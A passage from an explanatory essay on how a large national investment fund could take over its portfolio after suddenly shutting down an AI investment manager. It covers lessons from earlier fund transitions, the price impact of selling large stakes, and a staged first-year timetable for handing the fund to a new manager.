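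Much of that time went on choosing a pool, negotiating shareholder agreements and getting committees to approve them. A national fund with a signed interim mandate could skip most of this at the start, but it would have to do similar work to appoint a permanent manager. The British funds needed almost a year for that work, even though they were choosing among existing pools.

The British funds had another advantage because Brunel relied heavily on outside investment firms, which could keep running their portfolios while Brunel closed. If an AI manager had picked every investment itself, there would be no outside firms to keep running the portfolios when it was shut down.

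### When nobody can answer questions

In all these cases, the new manager or the client could ask the old one for help. AJO announced its closure in advance. Brunel's staff stayed for more than a year and answered 509 queries from ten clients in the year to September 2025, a significant portion of them about the move. The clients needed to ask this many questions even though they had worked with Brunel since it began and had seats on its oversight board.

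An AI manager that is replaced on schedule could answer such questions afterward as well as any human firm, and probably faster. If it is shut down suddenly, the team would have to rely on the fund's records and on the brokers and business partners who can confirm them.

Most of the unanswered questions will probably be about private assets, which transition managers generally don't handle, so these assets will take up a growing share of the team's time after the first few weeks.

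The fund can find gaps in its records before a shutdown by having staff practice working for a week without the AI manager. Whenever staff want to ask it something, they should write the question down and look for the answer in the records. If they write down 40 questions and find answers to 25, the fund should add answers to the other 15.

### Why a trillion-dollar fund has to move slowly

These handovers were all far smaller than Norway's fund. Brunel's clients moved about $56 billion in total, and Russell's six-year account never held more than $5 billion. A much larger fund faces a different problem because its own trades move prices.

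NBIM owns on average 1.5 per cent of each listed company. Suppose that 0.3 per cent of a company's shares change hands on a normal day and that the team limits itself to a tenth of that trading to avoid pushing the price down too far. Selling the whole stake would take 50 trading days, or ten weeks. A $100 billion fund with the same mix of shares would own about 0.06 per cent of the company and could sell in two days. If an AI manager had raised a stake to 10 per cent, the most NBIM may own, selling it would take 333 trading days, well over a year.

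The team can sell faster, but then it pays more in price impact. At the 30 basis points in the earlier example, moving Norway's fund would cost about $7 billion. The true cost would probably be higher, because the example assumed the price impact for a fund one twenty-fourth the size.

Other traders would make this worse if they knew what the fund was about to trade. Transition managers normally tell brokers only what types of securities they will trade, so that nobody can buy or sell ahead of them. A national fund would find it harder to hide its plans, because the AI manager's shutdown would probably be in the news and anyone can look up the benchmark the fund is moving toward. The owner can still keep the order and timing of the trades secret, and should avoid announcing a date by which the move will be complete.

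A large fund can also reduce how much it has to trade. The team could spend any new money from the state only on holdings the fund lacks, without selling anything first. If the AI manager had left too much of the fund in shares, the team could sell stock index futures to correct the overall mix quickly, then sell the shares over several months. Futures create more margin calls, so using them works only if the team already handles margin calls reliably.

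Large funds benefit most from stopping partway through the trading, as AJO's clients did. The positions that remain after the first 15 or 20 per cent would add little risk, and the fund could use new money and dividends to shrink them gradually.

### A timetable for the first year

The timetable below is for the hypothetical $100 billion fund after a sudden shutdown. It assumes that the owner has an interim mandate, a transition manager under contract and a team that has practised. The steps and times are the author's own judgments.

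| Period | What people do | When they can move on |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Cut off the AI manager's access at the custodian and brokers, and cancel or take over its open orders | Every broker has confirmed that no order is running unwatched |
| First day | Agree on a list of holdings with the custodian, answer margin calls, settle trades and alert the transition manager | The list matches, and the team can explain or has set aside every difference |
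| First week | Renew currency hedges, answer company notices, pay instalments to private funds and get an estimate of what the move will cost | The owner has approved the estimate and the first trades |
| First quarter | Trade the listed holdings toward the benchmark, riskiest positions first, then invest new cash, review private assets and start looking for a permanent manager | Tracking error on listed assets is within the interim limit |
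| First year | Test the permanent manager, hand over the fund in stages and publish the implementation shortfall | The new manager has run the whole fund for a quarter without a serious fault |

The team should make no large discretionary trades in the first week. At the rates in the worked example, a week's delay costs far less than selling $40 billion of holdings from a list that turns out to be wrong. The team should fund urgent payments from cash or by selling government bonds, which are easy to sell and value.

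For Norway's fund, the first hour and the first day would look much the same, except that there would be more brokers to call. The work planned for the first quarter would take a year or more, because some stakes would take that long to sell. The owner might therefore appoint a permanent manager before the interim move was complete, and in that case should let the new manager choose which of the remaining positions to keep.

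The last stage is the easiest to rush, because everyone will be tired, the forgone returns will be growing, and a promising successor will be waiting. The owner could start by giving the new manager a tenth of the fund for three months, with people checking its trades, and hand over the rest only if that goes well. If no successor was approved in advance, the search could easily make the interim last more than a year. Training new members should therefore start in the first month, even if everyone expects the interim to be short.
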